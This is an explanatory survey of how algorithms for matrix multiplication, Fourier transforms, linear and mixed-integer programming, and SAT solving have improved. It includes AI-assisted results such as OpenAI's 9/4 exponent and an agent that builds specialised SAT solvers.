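Matrix multiplication shows how much a step-count record can improve without affecting users. The school method takes n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, because each of the n² entries in the answer needs n of them. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The entries can themselves be matrices, so a program can split a large matrix into four blocks and apply the method again to the blocks. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, ten rounds of splitting reduce the count from 1.07 billion multiplications to 7^10, or 282 million. In general, the number of multiplications grows as n^(log₂7), or about n^2.81.

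Over the following decades, researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37 by combining increasingly elaborate versions of Strassen's trick, but the gains became tiny. The open-problem page *Matrix Multiplication* notes proofs that even broad generalisations of this approach cannot get below about 2.3078. Many still expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible, since any method must write down n² entries. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," Chris Umans of the California Institute of Technology told Quanta Magazine (2021).

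Researchers had been applying AI systems to the problem for several years. The reading list *Awesome AI for Math* includes AlphaTensor, from 2022, and AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from 2025. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically and builds on the best ones. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* applied AlphaEvolve to the optimisation problem at the core of the existing approach.

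That work probably produced the exponent of 2.371177, which *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) lists as the last record before OpenAI's results. The previous record was 2.371339. For matrices with a million rows, the improvement saves about 0.2 percent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. AlphaEvolve was tuning a known method that had little room left for improvement.

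OpenAI's model found a different method. According to Maier, a preprint from late September 2026 brought the matrix multiplication exponent below 2.258, and another from 2 October reached 9/4, or 2.25. The proof showed that suitable algorithms exist but did not construct one. Pass then constructed one explicitly, and so did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

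Pass's construction relies on a way to get several polynomial products with fewer multiplications. Suppose a program must multiply one polynomial, A, by c + 1 others, P₁, P₂ and so on. It can instead multiply A by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where multiplying by the variable z shifts every coefficient by one place. When the program adds these products with the right shifts, the middle terms cancel, leaving A × P₁ at one end and A × P₍c+1₎ at the other. The program can then use A × P₁ and the product with the first difference to find A × P₂, and repeat this step for the remaining products.

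If c is large enough, there is also a gap between the two surviving products, and Pass uses it to carry part of one further product. So c multiplications give c + 2 results, at the cost of slightly longer inputs. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and turns it into a scheme like Strassen's. The exponent can then come as close as desired to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 2, the exponent is 3, no better than the school method. With c = 10, it is 2.367, below the old record, and with c = 100, it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the exponent approaches 9/4.

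OpenAI's November proof added the matching lower bound, which fixed the exponent at 9/4. Until then, the best lower bounds had been constant multiples of n², such as 2.5n², so the exponent could still have been 2. Maier describes the proof as an argument by contradiction. A faster algorithm would make it possible to compress certain networks, which test whether all the words in a list are different, to a size smaller than other theorems allow.

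The Lean proof covers the exponent. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports an independent rebuild that passed two separate checkers. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that the lower bound was the bigger shock. He had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

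OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n-by-n matrices, which the Lean proof does not cover. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the minimum is about 3 million, or about 1/360 of the number of multiplications the school method uses. Strassen's method uses about a quarter as many as the school method.

No practical speedup has followed. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", a theorists' term for methods with constants so large that they would be faster only on impossibly large inputs. Maier likewise expects no change in practical computing. Under Sherry and Thompson's formula, the average improvement since 1940 for matrices with a million entries would still rise from about 5.2 to 6.2 percent a year.

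### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound, into its component frequencies. Computing it directly takes about n² steps for n samples. In 1965, James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which takes about n log n steps. For a million samples, the FFT needs roughly 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold improvement. It now runs in MRI scanners, audio software and mobile phones. The n log n growth rate remained the best known for about 60 years.

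The first improvement, in OpenAI's October release, reduced the log n factor to (log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's", as Aaronson puts it. If the exponent is exactly that, the saving for a million samples is about three parts in ten trillion, ignoring constant factors. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) concludes that the FFT is no longer the fastest method, but only in a very theoretical sense.

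In November, OpenAI proved that computing a discrete Fourier transform of length n takes about n × √(log n) operations, with upper and lower bounds that match except for arbitrarily small powers of log n. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result counts operations in a linear circuit, where each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. Earlier proofs that n log n operations were necessary all relied on added restrictions, such as a limit on the size of the weights, but the new lower bound needs no such restrictions. The proof comes with a Lean version, which a blogger rebuilt within a day. When the blogger changed the exponent in the theorem to a false value as a test, the checker rejected it.

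The same October release contained a method for multiplying n-digit whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, notes that experts had widely believed n log n to be the minimum. Many had also hoped for an exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication, which was too optimistic. Because experts misjudged both problems, their views on how much an algorithm can still improve are a poor substitute for a proven lower bound.

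The new Fourier method hasn't produced a practical speedup either. With a million samples, it reduces a factor of roughly 20 to roughly 4.5, so a program could run at most four to five times faster, before accounting for constant factors. There is no implementation, and OpenAI's paper doesn't give the size of those constants. The circuit model also leaves out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which Maier points out is most of the running time of real FFT programs. He expects scanners, audio software and numerical libraries to keep using the FFT.

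## Linear and mixed-integer programming solvers

Advances in linear and mixed-integer programming have mostly been practical, unlike the new Fourier and matrix methods. Solvers have become thousands of times faster, or millions by some measures, although the worst-case theory has changed little since the 1980s.

### A workshop with two products

Suppose a workshop makes tables and cabinets. Each table earns $500 and needs 6 hours of sawing and 1 day of assembly. Each cabinet earns $400 and needs 4 hours of sawing and 2 days of assembly. The workshop has 24 hours of sawing time and 6 days of assembly time. With T tables and C cabinets, the task is to maximise 500T + 400C under two constraints:

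- Sawing: 6T + 4C ≤ 24
- Assembly: T + 2C ≤ 6

This is a linear program because each line only adds fixed multiples of the unknowns. The best plan is 3 tables and 1.5 cabinets, which earns $2,100. If the workshop can only sell whole pieces, the problem becomes an integer program, which is a mixed-integer program where every unknown must be a whole number.

Rounding down to one cabinet earns $1,900, but making four tables and no cabinets earns $2,000. So a solver can't rely on rounding the linear answer, and real problems have too many whole-number plans to check one by one.

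### Simplex and interior-point methods

On a graph, the feasible plans fill a four-sided shape with corners at (T, C) = (0, 0), (4, 0), (3, 1.5) and (0, 3). At least one corner is always a best plan. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner as long as the profit rises. Here it goes from $0 to $2,000 to $2,100 and stops, because the next corner earns only $1,200. It can safely stop there because the shape has no dents, so a corner that earns more than its neighbours also earns more than every other plan.

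The dual simplex method starts with a plan that violates some constraints but is at least as profitable as any feasible plan, then adjusts it to satisfy every constraint. This is useful when someone adds a constraint to a solved problem, because the old solution is often such a plan.

Interior-point methods, also known as barrier methods, go through the middle of the shape. They subtract from the objective a penalty that rises steeply near the edges, find the best point, and then shrink the penalty in stages, which moves the best point towards the best corner.

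Worst-case theory has been a poor guide to which method is fastest in practice. Every known version of the simplex method takes exponential time on some specially built problems, yet it works well in practice. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, but according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation has performed satisfactorily. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 interior-point method runs in polynomial time and is also practical.

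Bixby, who helped create CPLEX and Gurobi, two of the leading commercial solvers, recalls in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) that people in the 1980s generally felt the simplex method would not improve much further. He credits Karmarkar's work on interior-point methods with reviving interest in the simplex method as well, and both kinds of solver improved rapidly around 1990.

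### How a solver avoids checking every plan

To find the best whole-number plan, a solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program, known as the relaxation. The workshop's relaxation earns $2,100, so no whole-number plan can earn more. The solver then splits the problem to exclude the 1.5 cabinets:

- With at least 2 cabinets, the best plan is 2 tables and 2 cabinets, for $1,800.
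- With at most 1 cabinet, the best plan is 3⅓ tables and 1 cabinet, for about $2,067.

The solver splits the second case again, into at most 3 tables or at least 4. The case of at least 4 gives a plan of four tables, which earns $2,000. Whole-number plans earn multiples of $100, so nothing under a ceiling of $2,067 can beat $2,000, and the solver can discard the case of at most 3 tables without examining it. This procedure is called branch and bound, and each linear program in the search is called a node.

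Cutting planes can make the splitting unnecessary. Halving the sawing constraint gives 3T + 2C ≤ 12, and adding the assembly constraint gives 4T + 4C ≤ 18, or T + C ≤ 4.5. Since T and C are whole numbers, T + C can be at most 4. This new constraint rules out the plan with 1.5 cabinets without ruling out any whole-number plan. Solving the relaxation with this constraint added gives four tables.

Presolve simplifies a problem before the search begins. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, gives the example of maximising x + y + z, where z = 0, 2x + 2y ≤ 1, and x and y are whole numbers that may be negative. Branch and bound never finishes, because after every split some case remains in which x and y add up to a half. Presolve removes z and halves the constraint to x + y ≤ 0.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, their sum can be at most 0, which is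 the answer. One customer's model with only 51 variables had the same flaw. After 1.4 days and 32 million nodes, the solver had not improved on its initial solution or bound.

Heuristics are quick ways to find good plans without proving they are the best. A good plan lets the solver discard more cases. If a heuristic had found the four-table plan at the start, the workshop's solver could have stopped after the first split.

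Together these parts can eliminate almost all of the search. On one supply-chain scheduling model in Bixby's slides, the 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 nodes, while the 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and examined 12 nodes.

### The CPLEX and Gurobi version tests

In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve releases of CPLEX, from 1991 to 2007, on a large set of real mixed-integer problems. His 2012 article gives the number of problems as 1,892, which Hernandez and Brown repeat. His slides give 1,852, as does Grace, who used an earlier set of his slides. The correct number is probably 1,852, although the exclusions listed on the 2017 slides would leave 1,862.

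All the releases ran on identical machines with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. For each pair of consecutive releases, Bixby calculated the geometric mean speedup on the problems that at least one of them had solved, counting unfinished runs as 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the eleven means gave a total speedup of more than 29,000-fold.

A direct comparison gives a very different answer. Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 releases on 1,734 problems and found an average speedup of only 67.9. An invented example shows how this can happen:

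| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1,000 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Problem B | Unfinished | Unfinished | 300 seconds |

The first step counts only problem A, which became 100 times faster. In the second step, A's speed did not change and B became 100 times faster relative to the time limit, for a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a 1,000-fold speedup, whereas comparing releases 1 and 3 directly gives 100-fold for each problem.

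The chained figure can therefore exceed the measured speedup on every problem in the test. The direct figure can be far too low, because release 1 might have needed several years to solve problem B. In Lodi's comparison, the 1991 release solved 15 percent of the problems within the time limit and the 2007 release solved 67 percent, so the limit cut short most of the 1991 release's runs.

Later estimates extend Bixby's chain with releases of Gurobi, whose first version performed about as well as CPLEX 11. Hernandez and Brown fitted a doubling time of 13 months over 21 years. Mazumder and Radchenko (2016), in *The Discrete Dantzig Selector*, cite a 780,000-fold gain from 1991 to 2015. Grötschel (2024) showed a chart in a lecture with a 6.4-million-fold gain by 2023. These figures all exclude faster hardware, but they have the same chaining problems as Bixby's.

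Even by this generous measure, progress has slowed. The 29,000-fold gain from 1991 to 2007 corresponds to a doubling every 13 months, and the remaining factor of about 220, over the next 16 years, to one every 25 months.

Some papers also multiply the chained figure by a very large hardware gain. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (2015) multiplies a 580,000-fold speedup from algorithms by a 320,000-fold speedup from hardware to get a total of about 200 billion. That hardware figure resembles the growth of the largest supercomputers, whereas Hernandez and Brown put the gain from Moore's law at about 1,500-fold over a similar period.

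### The release that used forgotten theory

The largest single speedup in Bixby's test came in 1998, when CPLEX 6.5 was more than ten times faster than version 6.0. Most of the ideas behind it were old. Dantzig and two colleagues had used cutting planes in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 42 cities, and in 1958 Ralph Gomory had published a method for generating them automatically. In 1983 and 1987, researchers modified commercial solvers and showed that cutting planes and presolve could solve real problems that had seemed intractable.

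Yet the integer methods in commercial solvers had changed little since the 1970s. Early attempts to automate cutting planes had failed in practice, which gave companies some reason for caution. Bixby also attributes the stagnation to the success and dominance of the 1970s solvers. For version 6.5, the CPLEX team set out to include as many of the unused ideas as possible.

At the average rate for 1991 to 2007, a tenfold gain equals about three and a half years of progress. The second-largest step, of nearly 5.5-fold in 1994, came from the dual simplex method maturing. These two steps out of eleven account for about 39 percent of the doublings. Ideas that had accumulated in research papers over decades produced a sudden jump in the performance of commercial solvers.

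The gains were also larger on hard problems. Koch and colleagues cite a test of 758 problems that compared the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX. The average speedup was about 12-fold, but it was 528-fold on problems that had taken the old version more than 27 hours.

### Where the 43 million comes from

Bixby's slides contain what appear to be the underlying measurements for Grötschel's production-planning model, which has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on this model, using a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it finished after 29.8 days. The 2003 version took 59.1 seconds on the same type of machine, making it about 43,500 times faster.

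The algorithmic factor was measured, but the 82 years was almost certainly calculated by multiplying 29.8 days by a hardware gain of 1,000. A computer from 1988 might not have had enough memory to hold the model.

The model was also unusual. Slides from CO@Work (2009), an optimisation course in Berlin, give times for a different linear model, used for next-day planning:

| Model | 1988 version | 1990s version | 2003–04 version | Total gain |
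|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production planning | 29.8 days | 1.5 hours (1997) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |
| Next-day planning | Over 40 hours | 18 minutes (1994) | 12 minutes | Over 200 |

The production-planning model kept getting faster to solve throughout the period. The next-day model got almost its entire speedup by 1994, when the dual simplex method replaced the original method. Across a larger set of linear programs, Bixby found that algorithms improved speed by an average factor of 3,300 between 1988 and 2004, about a thirteenth of the gain on Grötschel's model. Hardware contributed a further factor of 1,600, for a combined speedup of about 5 million. Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)* attributes the entire 5 million to algorithms.

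Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard linear programming algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, and in 2017 he still saw little progress. He estimated that slow linear programs were blocking about 2 percent of real mixed-integer problems. In one scheduling model, solving the first relaxation alone took 18 hours.

### From 2001 to 2020

Converted to yearly rates, the speedups that Koch and colleagues measured show how far the two kinds of problem have diverged:

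| Problem type | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20 (16% a year) | 9 (12% a year) | 180 |
| Mixed-integer | 20 (16% a year) | 50 (22% a year) | 1,000 |

Hardware contributed more than algorithms to the speedup in linear programming, but less in mixed-integer programming. Some of the ninefold linear gain could date from before 2004, so it may not contradict Bixby's account of a stall. Koch and colleagues also compared the fastest solver available for each problem in each period. They note that a given algorithm in a given solver often had not become faster, even though the best available choice had.

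For mixed-integer problems, a 50-fold speedup over about 20 years means speed doubled every three and a half years, much slower than the 13-month doubling time from the chained tests. The main reason is probably that the 50-fold figure covers only problems the old solvers could finish within a day.

The gains varied enormously between problems. New hardware and new software together solved one problem 57 times faster and another 43,725 times faster. The number of nodes fell from 467,454 to 192,719 on the first problem and from 28,354 to 1 on the second.

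Better algorithms also made many problems solvable for the first time. On the 149 problems that no old solver could solve, the best new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Faster computers alone would probably have solved few of these, since giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of 2 solved only 14 more test problems. Koch and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which a better algorithm first makes a problem solvable, then algorithms and hardware both speed up the solution, and once the problem is easy, only hardware helps.

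Some problems remain hard despite this progress. Mixed-integer programming is NP-hard, and *Operational Research* (2023) describes market split problems as especially difficult for solvers that combine branch and bound with cutting planes. Five problems from a 2003 benchmark collection were still unsolved when Koch and colleagues wrote. They also found that each new algorithmic idea was helping a smaller share of problems.

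### Solvers on graphics processors

Recent hardware has been harder for solvers to exploit. Extra processor cores let a solver examine more nodes at once, but better algorithms leave fewer nodes to examine. In Koch and colleagues' tests, the old solvers finished 2 of 339 problems at the first node, and the new ones finished 25. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for dense tables of numbers, but the tables in these problems are mostly zeros. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used GPUs.

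That has since changed, and a 2026 survey, *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, covers GPU acceleration among recent advances. o9 Solutions, a supply-chain software company that is working with Nvidia, tested Nvidia's GPU solver cuOpt on large linear programs. It reports a speedup of about 8-fold on the H100 chip and about 10-fold on the newer B200. With default settings, the H100 runs also produced plans that broke some constraints, but this problem did not appear on the B200.

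The company has a commercial interest in these results and claims them only for large linear programs. If they hold up more widely, they would end the long stall in linear programming. Mixed-integer solvers would benefit less, mainly on problems where the main obstacle is solving the first relaxation. At later nodes, the solver usually adds one constraint to a problem it has just solved, so the dual simplex method can continue from the previous solution.

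## Satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability (SAT) solvers take a logical formula and either find true-or-false values for its variables that make the whole formula true or prove that no such values exist. Unlike mixed-integer solvers, which look for the best solution that meets a set of constraints, SAT solvers look for any solution that does. Engineers use them to check circuits and software, and package managers use them to find compatible versions of programs.

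Worst-case theory is again a poor guide to practice, since solvers with exponential worst cases handle many industrial formulas with millions of variables.

### Backtracking and clause learning

Suppose a host is deciding whether to invite Ann, Ben and Carol. The variables A, B and C are true if that guest comes, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". There are four rules:

1. Ben or Carol must come: B ∨ C
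2. Carol won't come without Ben: B ∨ ¬C
3. If Ann and Ben both come, Carol comes too: ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ C
4. There isn't room for all three: ¬A ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬C

Each rule is a clause, and the formula is true if every clause is true. The number of combinations to check grows from eight with three variables to more than the number of atoms in the observable universe with 300.

The leading method of the early 1990s was backtracking search, or DPLL, after the initials of Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It sets one variable at a time, works out what the clauses then force, and goes back when two clauses conflict:

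- Ann comes and Ben doesn't. Rule 1 requires Carol and rule 2 forbids her, so this fails.
- Ann and Ben both come. Rule 3 requires Carol and rule 4 forbids her, so this fails too.
- Neither Ann nor Ben comes. Rules 1 and 2 conflict over Carol again.
- Ben comes without Ann. All four rules hold, with or without Carol.

The third attempt repeats the mistake of the first because the program keeps no record of why the first failed. Ann had nothing to do with that failure. If the program had first decided on 20 other equally irrelevant guests, it would have repeated the mistake about a million times in the worst case.

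Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) avoids this by working out the cause of each conflict. In the first attempt, rules 1 and 2 conflicted. If Carol stays away, rule 1 requires Ben, and if she comes, rule 2 requires him. Ben must come either way, so the solver adds the clause "B" to the formula. It then undoes its choices as far back as the new clause allows, which here is the start.

With Ben's invitation fixed, the solver tries inviting Ann. Rules 3 and 4 then conflict, and together they imply ¬A ∨ ¬B. Since Ben is coming, Ann can't come. The solver finishes after two conflicts instead of three, and it never again tries a plan without Ben. In real formulas, a learned clause usually contains several variables and rules out a huge number of combinations.

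Learned clauses also take up memory and time, so later solvers became better at deleting the unhelpful ones. Chaff, a solver from 2001, made another important improvement by watching only two entries in each clause. As long as neither is false, the clause can't force a variable's value, so the solver can skip it.

### What clause learning did for individual formulas

João Marques-Silva, one of the inventors of the early clause-learning solver Grasp, collected solving times for individual formulas, which Grace reproduces. Some of them, in seconds, are:

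| Year | ssa2670-136 | bf1355-638 | 2dlx__bug005 | c6288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 40.66 | 1,805 | Over 3,000 | Over 3,000 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 0.11 | Over 3,000 | Over 3,000 |
| 1998 | 0.95 | 0.04 | Over 3,000 | Over 3,000 |
| 2001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.9 | Over 3,000 |

The second formula became about 16,000 times faster to solve in two years. The records don't make clear which computers were used, but no hardware improved that much between 1994 and 1996. In a later comparison that named the solvers, Marques-Silva reported that Posit, a backtracking solver from 1994, needed 311 seconds for the same formula, while Grasp needed 0.02 seconds. Clause learning almost certainly explains the speedup.

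The last formula, c6288, was still unsolved in the later comparison, which included solvers up to 2008. Marques-Silva chose these formulas to illustrate fast progress, so they show how large a jump can be but not how common such jumps are.

A broader test comes from Fichte and colleagues, who ran a set of solvers by Donald Knuth on 200 formulas. Knuth had written them all in the same style and without hardware-specific tricks, so the differences between them mostly reflect the methods. On a 2019 computer with a limit of 900 seconds per formula, they solved:

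| | Without preprocessing | With preprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 4 | 45 |
| Clause learning | 98 | 104 |

Preprocessing, the counterpart of presolve in mixed-integer solvers, helped backtracking enormously but let clause learning solve only six more formulas. How much credit an improvement gets therefore depends on which other improvements the solver already has.

### The time-leap experiment

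Fichte and colleagues used the same 200 formulas to compare two decades of progress in hardware and algorithms. The formulas came from competitions in 2009 and 2012 and were hard enough to challenge new solvers without being hopeless for old ones. The experiment paired three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 with a Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon from 2019. Each run had at most 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory. The number of formulas solved was:

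| Solver | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old machine solved 94 formulas on average, against 80 for old solvers on the new machine. Both combinations solved 124 if we count every formula that at least one of the three solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

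Old solvers on the old machine solved an average of 53 formulas. The new machine alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but the two together added 138. The 70 formulas that required both make up about half of the total gain, more than either change added alone.

Counting solved formulas can create an interaction by itself, so this doesn't prove that new solvers make better use of new machines. If new hardware and new software each make every run exactly ten times faster, a formula that used to take 50,000 seconds takes 5,000 with either improvement and 500 with both. Only the combination meets the 900-second limit, so the count shows a gain that neither improvement produces alone, even though the speedups simply multiply.

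There are also signs of a real interaction between solver and hardware. MapleSAT, which won a major competition in 2019, was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. However, a solver whose methods help only in long runs would show the same pattern, since an old machine does much less work in 900 seconds.

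More seriously, nobody checked the solvers' answers. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the experiment "bogus" for this reason. zChaff declared one formula satisfiable within a tenth of a second, although the formula has no solution, and Grasp made the same mistake. Biere and colleagues counted at least nine discrepancies for the old solvers on new hardware. Some old solvers had built-in size limits and silently cut off longer clauses, which changes the formula. According to Biere and colleagues, correcting the errors makes the new solvers on old hardware look much better in comparison. The published table therefore probably understates the algorithmic gain.

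### Progress from one competition to the next

SAT researchers have held regular competitions since 2002. Grace compared the best times on industrial and handcrafted formulas that appeared in two consecutive competitions, using results from 2007, 2009 and 2011. Across 189 comparisons, a formula took on average 35 percent less time after two years, or 19 percent less per year. The yearly reduction was 13 percent from 2007 to 2009 and 36 percent from 2009 to 2011, when the organisers also switched to a newer processor with more memory. Grace thinks the difference is probably too large for the hardware to explain.

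The reductions in solving time were spread evenly from almost 0 to almost 100 percent, so the average was not typical. About 6 percent of the times changed by less than one percent, and a few formulas took two to ten times longer than before.

Formulas that were harder to begin with gained more:

| Best time in the earlier competition | Yearly reduction in time |
|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% |
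| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 24% |

Some of this may be luck. A formula that took unusually long in one competition would probably take less time in the next, even if solvers hadn't improved.

The 19 percent figure also depends on how Grace averaged. Suppose the time to solve one formula falls from 100 seconds to 1, while another still takes 100. Her method averages the fractions of the original times that remain, 0.01 and 1, so the time roughly halves. The geometric mean, which Koch and colleagues used for mixed-integer programming, would give a tenfold speedup. Because the changes were so uneven, her figure is lower than the one a geometric mean would give. It also leaves out formulas that a solver finished for the first time.

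Biere and colleagues took a longer view by rerunning competition winners and other important solvers on one type of computer from 2016. In the accompanying slides, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, give the results for 400 formulas from the 2022 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds:

| Year of solver | 1997 | 2001 | 2005 | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
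|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas solved | 7 | 47 | 148 | 190 | 201 | 237 | 237 | 276 | 281 |

Biere and colleagues describe yearly progress as mostly slow, with jumps every three to five years. They were responding to Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah, the inventors of Grasp, who had said there had been no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a breakthrough. No later idea transformed the field as clause learning did, but the accumulated improvements were large.

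The measured progress also depends on the choice of formulas. The 2008 solver solved 67 of 100 formulas from 2002 and the 2022 solver solved only 80, while on the newer formulas the number rose from 190 to 281. New solvers may do better on recent formulas because developers tune them on recent competitions. The older set may also have had fewer unsolved formulas that a better solver could handle. Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they may also be biased because they all take part in the competitions or help organise them.

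AI Index (2021), an annual report on AI from Stanford, found a similar pattern in an independent test of 15 solvers from 2016 to 2020 on 400 formulas from the 2020 competition. The best solvers barely improved until 2018, then improved a lot in both 2019 and 2020. The report attributes the success of the 2020 winner, Kissat, almost entirely to more efficient data structures and algorithms, and describes it as a triumph of good engineering. But Biere and colleagues, whose group includes Kissat's developers, say that people usually credit new search techniques instead.

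### Recent competitions

Kissat has remained the basis of most leading solvers. A new version won every category of the main track in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, and its closest rivals were descendants of earlier versions. In 2025, AE-Kissat-MAB won, solving 327 of 400 formulas, as Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. An official Kissat version came second with 321. AE-Kissat-MAB's developers had used a language model to help optimise the existing code.

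In 2026, a combination of Kissat and Satsuma won the main track. Satsuma looks for symmetries, such as interchangeable guests, so that the solver doesn't have to examine equivalent arrangements separately. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that entered the competition, gives these results:

| Track | Time limit | Formulas solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| One core | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
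| 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| 800 cores | 200 seconds | 301 |

The 800-core solver could use 32 times as much total processor time as the one-core winner, but solved only 9 percent more formulas. Its main advantage was speed, since its time limit was a 25th as long. Counts from different years aren't comparable because the formulas change, so the fall from 327 to 276 doesn't mean that solvers got worse.

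Competitions now also guard against the wrong answers that affected the time-leap experiment. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* for 2026 requires main-track solvers to provide a certificate for every answer. The certificate is a set of values that makes the formula true or, if none exists, a proof of this that a separate program can check.

### Automated specialisation

Reliable checking also makes it safe to use untrusted solvers. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI coding agent write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 groups of formulas. The formulas in a group share an origin, such as the same circuit-design task. Each solver needs to be fast only on its own group.

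The agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, had no general internet access and up to two hours to work on each solver. It could see 80 percent of the formulas in a group, and Green and colleagues tested the resulting solver on the other 20 percent. They ran the agent separately with three proof formats and kept the solver that did best on the formulas the agent had seen. For each group, they compared this solver with whichever of the four most recent competition winners did best on those same formulas.

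A solver's score was its running time, or 1,200 seconds if it failed to finish within 600. The specialised solvers scored 5 times better on average when the time to check the answers was included, and 12 times better when it was not. They beat the competition winners on 121 of the 189 groups. These ratios aren't pure speedups, because every solver that fails to finish within 600 seconds gets the same score, no matter how much longer it would need.

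An average solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. The first version was usually ready after 28 minutes, cost about $11, and was already 1.7 times better than the competition winners. Specialisation still makes sense only for people with many similar formulas. In simulations, it became the best choice for most groups once they had more than about 2,000 formulas to solve.

The agent chose known methods that suited each group and implemented them efficiently, rather than inventing new algorithms. In one group, for example, the problem is whether a given number of rooks fit on a chessboard under certain restrictions. A general solver works only with thousands of clauses, but the specialised solver detects the chessboard structure and uses it to prove that there are more rooks than the rows can hold. About 61 percent of the specialised solvers built answers or proofs directly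 from this kind of structure, and 58 percent used clause learning, often in combination with other methods.

The gains were extremely uneven. On one group, the specialised solver scored about 323,000 times better, even with proof checking included. On another, it scored 917 times better without checking but nearly 4 times worse with it, because its proofs took little computation to write but a lot to check. On its worst group, it scored 10,000 times worse than the competition winner. The test formulas for that group included one with renamed variables and reordered clauses, unlike any the agent had seen. The specialised solver won when that formula was excluded.

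When Green and colleagues ran the specialised solvers on formulas from other groups, most did not attempt them. The checkers detected one wrong answer, from a solver that dropped minus signs when a very long clause crossed the edge of its input buffer. The bug resembled those in the old solvers, but it did no harm.

Real applications were harder. Green and colleagues put specialised solvers into five existing systems, but only two, both for checking circuits, beat the original tools on new tasks. Some of the other systems reuse work from one formula to the next, which the specialised solvers couldn't do, and some skip the proofs.

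A general-purpose solver built from more than a hundred early specialised solvers also won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition, apparently the ranking for satisfiable formulas only. Specialisation can therefore improve general solvers too, at least when the formulas resemble those from past competitions. The group of formulas a solver was built for mattered more than how much was spent on it. With the same budget, the same agent produced enormous gains on groups with a simple hidden structure and little or no gain on the rest.

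## Chess and Go programs

Chess and Go programs have limited time to choose each move, so they improve by playing better, whereas satisfiability solvers improve mainly by answering faster. Playing strength is usually measured by Elo rating.

### Elo ratings

The Elo system converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player whose rating is d points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

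1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

This gives 50 percent for equal players, 76 percent for a 200-point lead and 91 percent for a 400-point lead. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan gives 2,200 as the informal threshold for a chess master. Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014 was the highest human rating at the time.

Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and they depend on which engines play each other. Stockfish, a free engine that has been among the strongest for over a decade, gained 631 points between versions 3 and 13 when its developers played versions against each other. It gained only 379 on a list that includes many different engines, according to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*.

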